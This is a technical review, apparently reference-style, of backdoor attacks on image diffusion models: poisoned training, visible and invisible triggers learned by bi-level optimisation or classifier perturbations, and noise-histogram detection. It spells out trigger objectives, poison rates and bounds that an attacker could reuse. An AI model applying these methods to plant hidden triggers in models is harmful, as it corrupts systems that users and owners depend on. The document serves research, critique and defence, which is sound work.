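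Other models were harder to attack. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face pictures, the attack worked at a poison rate of 20% but raised FID by 25% to 85%. A latent diffusion model needed a poison rate of 70% for the stop sign and the hat. For the score-based model, Chou and colleagues added training examples containing the trigger without a picture behind it. When these additions equalled 70% of the data set, the ASR reached about 70% and FID rose by 12.7%.

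The choice of sampler can also undermine a defence. Chou and colleagues had earlier proposed clipping, which forces every value back into the range from −1 to 1 after each sampling step. For a BadDiffusion model with the grey-box trigger, the hat target and a poison rate of 20%, clipping in the DDPM sampler raised the MSE to 0.109 and left FID at 8.9. For a VillanDiffusion model with the UniPC sampler, the backdoor survived clipping, with an MSE of 0.0005, and FID was 109. Clipping with UniPC also degraded a clean model's images, raising its FID from 11 to 185.

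### Who could run the Trojan sampler

Someone who publishes sampling code along with a model could include TrojDiff's sampler. The code would have to recognise Trojan noise and switch formulas, since the Trojan steps would spoil ordinary images. A user who read the code could then find the trigger. The publisher could more easily have the code return the target image directly, without a backdoored network.

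The operator of a hosted service controls the model, the sampler and usually the noise, but has little reason to hide a trigger from itself. An employee with access to the sampling program is a more plausible attacker, though they could also replace the output directly.

Anyone who has a copy of the model can run any sampler on it, but only on their own computer. They could still embarrass a company by showing that its model can produce an illegal image. Chou and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use for the trigger, as a watermark that a model's owner could use to recognise a copy.

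BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion better fit the scenario of an unsuspecting user. If the user happens to run a suitable sampler, the only control the attacker needs over the program is a way to get the trigger into its starting noise.

### Who supplies the starting noise

An image-generating program normally draws its starting noise from a random-number generator, unless the calling program supplies the noise. Letting users choose a seed, the number that starts the generator, would not help an attacker much, because every seed produces clean noise with a negligible chance of containing a visible trigger.

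An attacker who can tamper with the software that supplies the noise may not need a backdoored model. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) confines the attack to the random-number source and leaves the model untouched.

In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues argue that their scenario is practical by pointing to Waifu Diffusion, a third party's version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The example supports their claim that a backdoored model could spread, but doesn't explain how triggered noise would reach the model. *DisDet* assumes that users or attackers can access the starting noise. It concedes that this threat model "might currently seem impractical", but defends the research as a way to learn about the basic properties of backdoors.

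The evidence of danger in these papers comes from laboratory experiments and imagined cases, such as the start-up described by An and colleagues. The backdoored models used in the experiments came from the attacks' developers or from the developers' published code. This evidence doesn't show how often such attacks happen in practice, or whether they happen at all.

The scenario is more realistic when the trigger can be part of an input that users normally supply, such as the damaged picture given to a model that repairs pictures. Chou and colleagues added the stop-sign trigger to CIFAR-10 pictures that they had damaged in three ways, then had a model with a 20% poison rate restore them. With the hat as the target, the MSE was between 0.001 and 0.003 when the damage was added noise or a missing line. The attack was less reliable when a box was missing, with an MSE of about 0.022.

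Text prompts give an attacker an even easier route. Chou and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce the target whenever a caption ended with a chosen word, without altering the text encoder. The starting noise is clean and the network predicts plain ε, so the sampler needs no correction for a trigger. The invented word "mignneko" worked well on both caption sets they tried, one describing faces and the other Pokémon, while "anonymous" worked on the face captions but badly on the Pokémon ones. The encoder gave Pokémon captions very similar vectors with and without "anonymous", so the model had trouble distinguishing them.

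## Learning an invisible trigger by bi-level optimisation

In all the attacks described so far, a person chose the trigger, whether a stop sign, a cartoon or an invented word. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng have the training program search for a trigger too faint to notice. The best trigger depends on the model, and training keeps changing the model so that it responds to the trigger. They treat this as bi-level optimisation, which means optimising one set of variables when a second set must be the solution of its own optimisation problem.

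### One problem inside another

An example with two numbers, θ and δ, shows the structure of bi-level optimisation. The inner problem is to choose the δ that minimises (δ − θ)², which is δ = θ for any θ. The outer problem is to choose the θ that minimises (θ − 4)² + δ², given that δ will be the inner solution.

Choosing θ and δ independently would allow an outer loss of 0, at θ = 4 and δ = 0. But the inner problem always sets δ equal to θ, so the outer loss is (θ − 4)² + θ², which has a minimum of 8 at θ = 2.

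In the attack, θ stands for all the parameters of the diffusion network and δ for the trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already used bi-level optimisation to learn invisible triggers for image classifiers. But the inner problem takes far more computation for a diffusion model, because producing an image requires many runs of the network, while a classifier needs only one.

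### The two objectives

For an unconditional model, Li and colleagues add the trigger δ to clean noise ε. Let S(ε_θ, ε + δ) be the image that the sampler produces from this input with the network ε_θ, and let y be the target. The inner problem is to find the trigger δ* that solves

minimise E ‖S(ε_θ, ε + δ) − y‖² over δ, subject to |δ_i| ≤ C for every entry i

The average is over random draws of ε, so the same trigger has to work with any noise. The bound C limits the trigger's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of its entries. The objective doesn't reward a trigger for being fainter than C requires, so the attacker sets the faintness by choosing C.

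The outer problem is to find the network parameters θ that minimise the training loss when the trigger is δ*. For an ordinary training image, the loss is the same as in clean training. For a poisoned example it is

‖ε + w_t δ* − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) δ* + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖²

The network's input follows BadDiffusion's path from the target to triggered noise. Shifting the prediction target by w_t δ* allows a deterministic sampler to remove the trigger.

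The inner loss, used to train the trigger, compares finished images, so improving the trigger requires generating whole images. The outer loss, used to train the network, compares noise estimates at a single random step and therefore takes no more computation than ordinary training. Both losses fall when triggered noise leads to the target. In principle, a trigger that already steers the model towards y leaves the network with less to learn.

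### How training approximates the solution

Li and colleagues alternate between the inner and outer problems, because solving the inner one completely after every small change to the network would take far too long. The training program makes a few small improvements to the trigger with the network fixed, then one small improvement to the network with the trigger fixed, and repeats. Each round starts from the previous round's trigger.

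If an improvement pushes the trigger over the bound, the program projects it, replacing it with the nearest trigger within the bound. Truong and Le, who use the same method in their attack, describe the projection as clipping each entry to the range from −C to C. With C = 0.2, an entry of 0.27 becomes 0.2 and an entry of −0.05 stays unchanged.

Improving the trigger requires a gradient, which measures how the inner loss would change if each entry of δ changed slightly. Computing it means working backwards through every sampling step while keeping the network's intermediate results from all the steps in memory, which is infeasible with DDPM's thousand steps. In *A First-order Generative Bilevel Optimization Framework for Diffusion Models*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues likewise say that traditional bi-level methods fail on diffusion models partly because sampling is too computationally demanding.

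Li and colleagues solve this by generating the images for the inner problem with a short DDIM run. They use 10 steps for CIFAR-10, 5 for the photographs in their inpainting experiments and only 3 for CelebA-HQ, which has the largest images. Images from these short runs are rougher than those from a full run, but good enough to show in which direction the trigger should change.

Alternating in this way does not solve the stated problem exactly, because each network step treats the trigger as fixed, although the best trigger changes with the network. In the example with two numbers, suppose the program starts at the true solution, θ = 2 and δ = 2. With δ fixed at 2, raising θ towards 4 reduces the outer loss, so the program raises θ. The next inner step raises δ to match. The process settles at θ = 4 and δ = 4, where the outer loss is 16 instead of 8.

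The bound can remove this error. If the example also requires |δ| ≤ 1, the inner solution is δ = 1 for every θ above 1, so δ no longer changes with θ. The true solution is then θ = 4 with a loss of 1, and alternating steps find it. By the same reasoning, which is this reference's own, entries of a real trigger that lie at the bound do not change when the network changes slightly, so ignoring their response introduces no error. Li and colleagues do not report how many trigger entries lie at the bound.

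The program also adds error by taking only a few steps towards the best trigger in each round and by evaluating the trigger on images from a much shortened sampling run. These approximations don't weaken the evidence that the attack works, because that evidence comes from the trained model. But a more exact method might find triggers that work at even smaller bounds.

A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues did not train a model on a random pattern with the same bound, so their results do not show how much the search contributes. A random pattern might also work, because at a bound of 0.2 a CIFAR-10 trigger can shift the noise by up to 11 standard deviations along its own direction (calculated for this reference). That is a strong signal, both for a network learning the trigger and for anyone testing the noise. But Truong and Le observed that some triggers work much better than others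 under identical training conditions, so searching for a good one probably helps.

### Drawing the trigger at random

The trigger described so far is universal. The attacker adds the same δ to every input, so triggered noise has the distribution N(δ, I). Li and colleagues also propose a "sample-specific" trigger, where the attacker draws a random δ′ from N(δ, I) for each input and adds it to the clean noise. They expect this trigger to evade defences that look for one fixed pattern. The search still optimises only the centre δ.

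The formula makes the triggered input more spread out than clean noise, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. Since δ′ and ε are independent and each has variance 1, their variances add, and their sum has the distribution N(δ, 2I). Its standard deviation is about 41% higher than that of clean noise, so a simple measurement of the spread would expose it. The bound also now limits only the centre δ, not the trigger itself. With C = 0.2, about 84% of the entries of δ′ exceed the bound (calculated for this reference).

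Dividing the sum by √2 would bring the variance back to 1, but the published formulas omit this step. The rescaled sum would follow N(δ/√2, I), the same distribution that a universal trigger of δ/√2 produces. Drawing the trigger at random would then achieve nothing, because the random part of δ′ is only more noise. Even without rescaling, averaging many triggered inputs would cancel the noise and reveal δ. A trigger avoids this weakness only if it depends on the input it is added to, as in the attack on photographs described below.

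### Results for triggers in noise

The main CIFAR-10 experiment uses a universal trigger with a bound of 0.2, a poison rate of 5% and the picture of a hat as the target. The backdoored model has an FID of 11.76, compared with 12.80 for a clean model, and an MSE of 0.0031. On CelebA-HQ, with a poison rate of 30% and a cat as the target, the FID is 11.19, compared with 12.39 for a clean model, and the MSE is 0.0046.

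Li and colleagues report no ASR, so the MSE is open to interpretation. An unaltered model scored about 0.24 for the hat in Chou and colleagues' experiments, so an average of 0.0031 could mean that about one triggered image in 80 misses the target completely and the rest are perfect copies, or that all the copies have slight errors. Either way, the result is much better than BadDiffusion's at the same poison rate, although the training and sampler were different.

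The randomly drawn trigger gave an even lower MSE on CIFAR-10, 0.000018, with an FID of 12.86. The doubled variance may explain this, because it gives the network a second way to detect the trigger. The poison rate may also have been different, since Li and colleagues do not state it for this experiment.

They then varied the bound, again on CIFAR-10:

| Bound C | Hat: FID | Hat: MSE | Cat: FID | Cat: MSE |
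|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.01 | 0.0023 | 12.92 | 0.0028 |
| 0.2 | 12.44 | 0.000081 | 12.56 | 0.000010 |
| 0.3 | 12.38 | 0.0011 | 12.69 | 0.00060 |
| 0.4 | 12.35 | 0.00019 | 12.93 | 0.0000028 |

The backdoor works even with a bound of 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. For both targets, the MSE is higher at 0.3 than at 0.2, although a looser bound should make the attack easier, because every trigger allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3. Chance differences between training runs or an inexact search for the trigger could explain this. The hat result at 0.2 also has an MSE 38 times lower than the main experiment, which used the same bound and target. A higher poison rate would explain both the lower MSE and the somewhat higher FID.

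The poison rate matters more than the bound does. With the hat as the target, training from scratch gave these results:

| Poison rate | FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 12.80 | – |
| 5% | 11.76 | 0.0031 |
| 30% | 14.98 | 0.000064 |
| 40% | 15.88 | 0.0000023 |
| 50% | 18.31 | 0.0000023 |

The FID is 17% worse than the clean model's at 30% and 43% worse at 50%, although Li and colleagues describe the 50% result as comparable. An attacker has little reason to use such high rates, since at 5% the copies are already close and ordinary images appear unharmed.

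Fine-tuning an existing model looks like the better option for an attacker. At a poison rate of 10%, the FID was 8.22 and the MSE 0.00003 after 30 epochs (passes through the training data), falling to 6.40 and 0.000006 after 100. Raising the poison rate to 50% barely changed the FID, perhaps because the model had learned to make ordinary images before the attack.

Li and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models have a lower FID than the clean model. But the clean model's FID of 12.80 appears to come from a model they trained from scratch, and they don't give the FID of the pre-trained model before the attack. Like TrojDiff's extra training, the fine-tuning may have made a good model worse.

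One model can also hold two triggers with different targets. Li and colleagues report an MSE of 0.0044 for one and 0.000002 for the other, with an FID of 13.77. When they sampled from a single-trigger model with DPM-Solver, the MSE was again 0.0031. The FID was 9.50, but they compare it with the same 12.80 as before, which probably belongs to DDIM, so the comparison doesn't show whether the backdoor affected the quality of ordinary images with DPM-Solver.

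Training from scratch on one graphics card took about 3 days for CIFAR-10 and 12 days for CelebA-HQ. Li and colleagues attribute the long CelebA-HQ run to the image size and the repeated sampling in the inner problem, and leave faster training to future work. Later attacks fix the trigger before training the diffusion model. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) learn the trigger using an image classifier, while Truong and Le optimise it once on a clean diffusion model.

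### Hiding the trigger in a photograph

Li and colleagues also attack text-guided inpainting, in which the model fills a masked region of a user's photograph to match a text description. The model receives the masked photograph, the mask and the text, along with ordinary starting noise. Li and colleagues place the trigger in the unmasked part of the photograph. When it is present, the model produces the target image regardless of the text.

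A small neural network computes a separate, input-aware trigger for each photograph from the masked photograph, the mask and the target. The program sets the trigger to zero inside the masked region, because every pixel there is 0 and any deviation would stand out. The inner problem now adjusts the network instead of a single δ, with the same kind of bound on the network's output.

For a poisoned example, the diffusion network receives a noisy version of the target together with a triggered photograph. Writing x̃ for the masked photograph, M for the mask and c for the text, the loss is

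‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, t, x̃ + δ, M, c)‖²

As with triggers in text prompts, the sampler has no trigger to remove.

Making the model ignore the text takes an extra measure. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the text and once without, and combines the two noise estimates:

(1 − s) · ε_θ(without text) + s · ε_θ(with text)

The number s sets how strongly the text steers the image. If the two estimates are equal, the text has no effect at any value of s. The training program therefore leaves out the text in half of the examples, so that a triggered photograph leads to the target with or without the text.

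Invisibility matters more in a photograph than in noise. People look at photographs and know how a sky or a face should appear, whereas they don't normally look at the starting noise and have no clear idea what a particular sample should look like. Smooth areas of a picture also show faint patterns that noise would hide. Li and colleagues therefore use a much tighter bound of 0.04. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, this is about five of the 255 brightness steps in a standard digital picture (calculated for this reference).

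They tested the attack on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, at 64 × 64 pixels and with both rectangular and irregular masks. Fine-tuning took about 30 minutes and used roughly 10,000 images. Over about 40,000 test images, the MSE between the triggered outputs and the hat was 0.0069, so the model must have ignored the text in nearly all cases. On photographs without the trigger, the FID was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean model. LPIPS, another measure of difference between images, was 0.064 for both models.

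These quality figures are less reassuring than they look. The FID is so low for both models probably because an inpainted picture keeps much of the original photograph, and the score might hardly change if only the filled-in region got worse.

Users supply the photographs, so the attacker needs no access to the starting noise. It is less clear who the attacker would be, because in the experiments the program computes the trigger after choosing the mask. Someone who posts a triggered photograph online for others to edit cannot know which part they will mask, and the mask would erase part of the trigger. Li and colleagues do not test whether a trigger made for one mask works with another, so their results apply most directly to an attacker who masks and submits the photograph personally.

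### Whether people can see it

Li and colleagues support their claim that the triggers are invisible with example pictures and the size of the bound, but report no test with human viewers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* that these triggers "remain perceptible to human observers", but they report no viewing test of them either. For their own attack on an image-editing model, they create the trigger with existing watermarking programs, which hide a message in a picture.

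Their measurements allow a rough comparison. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses how little a picture has changed, and higher values mean smaller changes. Their three watermarking programs performed as follows at a poison rate of 10%:

| Watermarking program | PSNR (decibels) | ASR | Unmarked photographs that produced the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 37.9 | 55.2% | 11.4% |
| StegaStamp | 31.9 | 95.6% | 0% |
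| RoSteALS | 28.4 | 89.4% | 0.3% |

A trigger with a bound of 0.04 has a PSNR of at least 34, again assuming pixel values from −1 to 1 (calculated for this reference). By this measure, the triggers of Li and colleagues change a photograph less than the two watermarks that worked well do. But PSNR is only a rough guide to what people see, because a faint regular pattern can be more noticeable than a stronger irregular one. The photographs were also different sizes, 64 pixels wide for Li and colleagues and 256 for the watermarks.

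The VINE watermark changed the pictures least and was by far the least effective. The model often failed to distinguish photographs marked with VINE from unmarked ones. The image-editing model works on a compressed representation of the photograph, and the attack worked best with the watermark that altered this representation most. A change that is hard to see can still alter the representation a lot, so an attacker would look for a watermark that makes this kind of change.

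A trigger in a photograph may also have to survive editing before the photograph reaches the model. With StegaStamp, the ASR was 85.1% after compression to JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, but only 20.1% after blurring, 19.7% after cropping and resizing, and 1.9% after rotation. Li and colleagues report no such tests. Their triggers could be more fragile than StegaStamp's, because the search never includes distorted photographs.

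*Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also attacks image-to-image models. It hides a faint version of the target in the input photograph by altering the photograph's frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that make up a picture. The model learns to bring out whatever is hidden there, so the attacker can choose a new target after training. This worked in about 98% of cases on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

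### The backdoor as a watermark

Li and colleagues also test a backdoor as an owner's watermark, a use Chou and colleagues had suggested. The owner hides the backdoor in an inpainting model before releasing it. If a suspicious service appears later, the owner sends it photographs containing the trigger and compares the results with the target. The owner doesn't need access to the model's parameters. Because the trigger is invisible, the service's operator is less likely to notice the test and block it.

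In Li and colleagues' experiment, 50 queries gave an average MSE of 0.022 for the marked model and 0.452 for an unmarked one. With 1,000 queries, the averages were 0.027 and 0.448. They suggest treating a model as a copy if its average is below 0.1. If each query either hits the target exactly or misses it completely, the marked model would have to miss on more than a fifth of queries to escape detection (calculated for this reference). Its average over 1,000 queries corresponds to about one miss in 17. Fifty was the smallest number of queries they tried, and fewer would probably be enough.

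The experiment tests only the easy case, in which the suspect model is an unaltered copy. A thief could fine-tune the inpainting model or slightly blur every incoming photograph, but Li and colleagues do not test the watermark against either change. The marked model's MSE is also about four times that of the attacked inpainting model, and they do not explain why.

*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden trigger defensively, to prevent unauthorised use of a model. Its image-restoration models work properly only when the input contains a hidden signature, and otherwise produce a warning picture. The owner keeps the program that creates the signatures, so a stolen model is useless without it. Qin and colleagues train this program and the diffusion model together to reduce one shared loss, so there is no inner optimisation problem to solve.

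They also tested how well a fixed signature and an input-aware one withstand a thief who has the full model and searches for a substitute by optimisation. The table gives the share of inputs on which the substitute produced usable images:

| Task | Fixed signature | Input-aware signature |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing the resolution | 98.5% | 0% |
| Inpainting | 69.2% | 0% |
| Removing blur | 99.97% | 0.04% |

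The thief in this test looked for a single pattern that would work on every picture. For a fixed signature, such a pattern exists, and the search reconstructed it closely. For an input-aware signature, the search found only unstructured noise. It would be a harder test if the thief tried to imitate the signature program by training a second network to compute a pattern for each picture.

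## Learning invisible triggers without the two-level loop

Two later attacks avoid the bi-level method's repeated trigger search by settling on a trigger before training the diffusion model with VillanDiffusion's method. UIBDiffusion, by Han and colleagues, uses an image classifier to find the trigger, while TooBad, by Truong and Le, uses a clean diffusion model.

### A pattern made to mislead classifiers

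An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture that makes a classifier give it a wrong label. Usually the change works only for that picture. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern v that misleads the classifier C on most pictures:

C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for most pictures x

The original algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. For each, it looks for the smallest addition to v that pushes the picture across the boundary between two classes, then brings v back within its bound.

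Han and colleagues found that these patterns made weak triggers, so they train a small generator network instead. From random input, it produces an additive pattern τ and a distortion f that moves pixels slightly. The training program applies both to each picture and adjusts the generator to reduce

L = −H(C(x ⊗ f + τ), C(x))

Here x ⊗ f is the distorted picture, and the cross-entropy H measures how much the classifier's outputs for the altered and original pictures disagree. Because of the minus sign, more disagreement means a lower loss. The attacker keeps τ as the trigger and discards f.

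This loss includes neither the target nor the diffusion network, whereas the inner problem of the bi-level method includes both. The attacker can therefore reuse one pattern for any target and any diffusion model, and the search involves no sampling. However, the search does not favour patterns that lead towards the target, so the later training has to create the whole link between pattern and target.

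Han and colleagues give two reasons why such a pattern should work as a trigger. It shifts the noise distribution in much the same way as a visible trigger, and it has no recognisable shape for a defender to reconstruct. The first reason doesn't explain why this pattern should beat any other, because every pattern of the same overall size shifts the noise by the same amount. A more specific explanation, which is this reference's own, is that classifiers and diffusion networks both learn to detect local patterns in pictures. A pattern that strongly affects a classifier's detectors may also be easy for a diffusion network to notice. A random pattern of the same size would have been a good test of this, but Han and colleagues compare τ only with other adversarial perturbations:

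| Trigger | ASR | MSE | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | 43.75% | 0.092 | 0.619 | 20.9 |
| GUAP, an earlier method with distortion | 0% | 0.079 | 0.193 | 41.9 |
| UIBDiffusion | 100% | 0.00053 | 0.997 | 19.8 |

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Han and colleagues explain that the original perturbation barely shifts the noise, and that GUAP's distortion depends on the image and interferes with the backdoor. If the original perturbation was weaker, the comparison may reflect a stronger trigger more than a better pattern.

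The ASR of 43.75% is exactly 7 out of 16, which suggests that Han and colleagues counted successes in a small sample. The other two measures suggest a higher success rate. If every image either matched the target perfectly or missed it completely, an MSE of 0.092 and an SSIM of 0.619 would both correspond to about 62% successes (calculated for this reference, assuming an MSE of 0.24 for a miss). The original perturbation was clearly worse than UIBDiffusion's trigger, but probably by less than the ASR suggests.

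The finished trigger changes each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 0.04, while the visible trigger changes values by up to 0.47. In the appendix, Han and colleagues generate triggers with two classifiers, VGG and ResNet. At a poison rate of 5%, the triggers from both reach an ASR of 100%, with an MSE of about 0.002. The attack also works at 5% with a picture of a shoe as the target. Score-based models are much harder to attack. Their ASR was 12% at a poison rate of 50%, and passed 80% only when the rate was 98%.

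### A trigger that already steers the clean model

TooBad's search does involve the target. Truong and Le reason that some triggers happen to push a clean model's output closer to the target than others do, so an attacker should look for the best one before training begins. With the clean model frozen, Truong and Le solve

minimise E ‖√ᾱ_t y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖² over δ

where M(ε + δ, t) is the partly finished image that the sampler has reached by step t, starting from triggered noise. The first two terms are the target y with the amount of noise that belongs to step t. The average covers random steps and random noise.

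This loss favours different triggers at different timesteps (worked out for this reference). At t = 0 no noise is left, and the loss compares the finished image with the target, exactly as in the inner problem of the bi-level method. At t = T sampling has not started, so the noise cancels and the loss is close to ‖δ‖², which favours a small trigger regardless of the target. At the steps in between, the loss is lower for triggers that keep the sampler on a path towards the target.

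The search limits each entry of δ to an absolute value of at most 0.15 and allows at most 20% of the entries to be nonzero, which on CIFAR-10 means 614 of 3,072. After each update, the program clips the trigger as in the bi-level method, then keeps the largest 20% of the entries and sets the rest to zero.

According to Truong and Le, this shortens the later training because the model's output is already close to the target when training starts. The network then needs fewer changes, and so fewer poisoned examples and fewer passes through the data. But a clean model's output probably can't get very close to the target. Noise with such a faint trigger still resembles clean noise, so the model will mostly produce images it could have produced without the trigger. The search can perhaps favour images with the target's colours and layout.

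The three methods differ as follows:

| Method | What the trigger search tries to achieve | Network used in the search | When the search runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-level | Finished images match the target | The diffusion model under attack | Throughout training |
| UIBDiffusion | A classifier changes its labels | An image classifier | Before training |
| TooBad | Images match the target at every step of sampling | A clean diffusion model | Before training |

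An attacker can also improve the trigger after training. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) start with an ordinary trigger, train the backdoor briefly, and then refine the trigger to suit the backdoored model. They report an ASR of nearly 100% with 10 to 20 times fewer training epochs. A trigger fixed before training, as in TooBad, may therefore not be the best one for the finished model.

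### TooBad's results

In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with the hat as the target, Truong and Le trained all three attacks in the table for 50 epochs. The ASR was:

| Poison rate | TooBad | VillanDiffusion, stop sign | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 94% | 1% | 2% |
| 3% | 93% | 3% | 7% |
| 5% | 98% | 38% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 96% | 74% |

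The lowest rate corresponds to 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. At that rate, the ASR was 66% with a cat as the target and 63% with a stop sign. At 5%, it was 99% for both. TooBad also reached an ASR of 98% at a poison rate of 5% on a latent diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ. At 10%, its advantage over VillanDiffusion is small. Truong and Le write that TooBad is better on every measure there, but VillanDiffusion has the higher SSIM, 0.986 compared with 0.961.

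The trigger search takes about 5 minutes, and 50 epochs of training take about 2 hours. At a poison rate of 5%, the ASR is close to 100% after 3 to 5 epochs, so the whole attack could take less than 20 minutes (calculated for this reference). The bi-level attack needed about 3 days on CIFAR-10, but in that experiment the model was trained from scratch on different hardware.

Truong and Le argue that low poison rates make the attack more practical because attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data. That assumption doesn't fit their own attack well, because the attack also changes the training loss, and someone who controls the loss can normally choose the mix of examples too. For such an attacker, the main benefits of a low rate are shorter training and less damage to ordinary images.

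A faint trigger also limits how well any attack can work, because triggered noise and clean noise overlap, and a sample in the overlap could be either kind. On CIFAR-10, the two distributions overlap by about 6% even when the trigger is as strong as TooBad's limits allow (calculated for this reference). An ASR of 98% is then possible only if at least 4% of clean noise also produces the target.

A user who generated a hundred ordinary images would see about four hats on average, which would reveal the backdoor. Truong and Le evaluate ordinary images with FID, which does not directly measure whether these hats appear. If they do not appear, the triggers in the experiment must have been stronger than the stated limits allow.

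### Conflicting results for UIBDiffusion

The ASR of 16% that Truong and Le measured for UIBDiffusion at a poison rate of 5% is far below the 100% in the original experiments. Both teams attacked a DDPM on CIFAR-10 with the hat as the target:

| Measurement at a 5% poison rate | Han and colleagues | Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion: ASR | 100% | 16% |
| UIBDiffusion: MSE | 0.0017 | 0.187 |
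| UIBDiffusion: SSIM | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion: ASR | 56% | 38% |

The two teams disagree about which attack is better. Their results differ just as much at lower rates. At a rate of 2%, Han and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.96 for UIBDiffusion, while Truong and Le found an ASR of 2%.

The definition of success can't explain the difference, because MSE and SSIM do not depend on that definition. The main training settings can't explain it either, since both teams used 50 epochs, the same learning rate and batch size, and a sampler that adds fresh noise over 1,000 steps. The choice of classifier is also unlikely to be the cause, because both original classifiers gave 100%.

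The strength of the trigger is a better candidate for explaining Truong and Le's lower result. UIBDiffusion multiplies τ by an adjustable factor before adding it to a picture. Han and colleagues found that raising this factor from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the ASR and shortened training. With 0.1, the ASR reached 100% at a poison rate of only 2%, though some of the copies were poor. Truong and Le say they followed the original settings for generating the trigger, but do not give the factor they used. A weaker trigger could have lowered their result considerably.

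A small difference could also matter a lot at a 5% poison rate, because UIBDiffusion reached a high ASR in the original experiments only after about 40 of the 50 epochs. A slightly slower run might have ended before the backdoor formed. This would not fully explain Truong and Le's ASR of only 74% at a 10% poison rate.

Another possible explanation lies in the published formula. In UIBDiffusion, the triggered picture r in VillanDiffusion's forward process is an ordinary training picture plus the faint pattern. Poisoned examples near the last step therefore contain almost a whole training picture, but at sampling time the noise contains only the pattern. The network could learn to respond to the picture instead of the trigger, and whether it does may depend on details of the program. This explanation is this reference's own, and neither team tested it.

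The original figures also seem inconsistent with each other. Han and colleagues measured the size of their CIFAR-10 trigger (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as 1.80. With a trigger this small, an ASR of 100% would mean that at least 37% of clean noise also produced the hat. If they measured it on pixel values from 0 to 1, the trigger is twice as large on the model's scale, and the minimum falls to 7% (both percentages were calculated for this reference). Either share would probably have worsened the FID noticeably, yet the FID stayed close to the clean model's.

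The trigger in the noise was therefore probably stronger than the measured one. Han and colleagues mention that, at a poison rate of 0%, the DDPM turned triggered noise into black images, which is hard to explain if the trigger changes each value by only about 0.04. The program may have treated the faint pattern as an image with values from 0 to 1 and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. Values near 0 would then become values near −1, which is black, and adding the result would darken all the noise, making the trigger strong and visible. Inspecting the code could confirm or rule out this guess. Even if correct, it would not fully explain the disagreement, because Truong and Le also saw black images from UIBDiffusion at low poison rates.

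The results for VillanDiffusion are inconsistent too. In their preprint, Han and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.69 at a poison rate of 5%, which fits the ASR of 56% fairly well. The conference version keeps the same ASR but raises the SSIM to 0.99, which can't be right if 44% of the images missed the target.

For score-based models, Truong and Le found a higher ASR for UIBDiffusion than the original experiments did, 65% compared with 12% at a poison rate of 50%. Their reproduction therefore did not weaken the attack in every setting. Their MSE for this model, 0.412, is too high for pixel values from 0 to 1 if 65% of the images matched the target closely, so it must use another scale or contain an error.

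### Which attack came first

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, published in June 2024, states that all earlier attacks on diffusion models used visible triggers. Han and colleagues describe UIBDiffusion, which appeared later that year, as the first imperceptible backdoor attack on these models. The bi-level attack in the June paper has the better claim, because it came first and the tightest bound in its experiments is no larger than the factor of 0.1 that UIBDiffusion uses for a stronger trigger.

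Truong and Le make the narrower claim that TooBad is the first attack to optimise triggers directly within the diffusion process, but the bi-level method already did this with its short DDIM runs. TooBad adds a trigger search on a frozen clean model, before any backdoor training, with a loss that covers the intermediate steps. Truong and Le cite the bi-level paper but compare TooBad only with VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion, so their results do not show whether the simpler search finds better triggers than the two-level loop.

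## Testing the input noise, and triggers trained to pass the test

The trigger searches described so far hide the trigger from a person, but a statistical test of the whole input may still reveal it. In *DisDet* (February 2024; journal version June 2025), Sui, Phan and colleagues built such a test and then trained a trigger to pass it.

### Comparing histograms

The detector sorts the values of an input into 50 bins and counts how many fall into each. Dividing the counts by the total turns this histogram into a probability distribution P. The detector compares P with the histogram Q of clean Gaussian noise, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

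KL(P, Q) = Σ P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

The sum runs over the bins. The divergence is zero if the two histograms are identical and grows as they differ more. With two bins, for example, an input with 60% of its values below zero and 40% above has a divergence of 0.02 from an even split.

Even clean noise scores above zero, because a finite sample never matches its distribution exactly. On CIFAR-10, clean inputs score 0.031 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.012. Sui and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above the average, at 0.067, and the detector flags any input that reaches it. On CelebA the threshold is only 0.016, because inputs have four times as many values and chance affects their histograms less.

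| Input | CIFAR-10: average score | CelebA: average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean noise | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| TrojDiff, Hello Kitty trigger | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| BadDiffusion, eyeglasses trigger | 0.269 | 0.260 |
| Threshold | 0.067 | 0.016 |

The detector caught every input that carried one of these triggers and passed about 99.9% of clean inputs. Checking one CIFAR-10 input took 0.0014 seconds. A false alarm does little harm, since the program can draw new noise.

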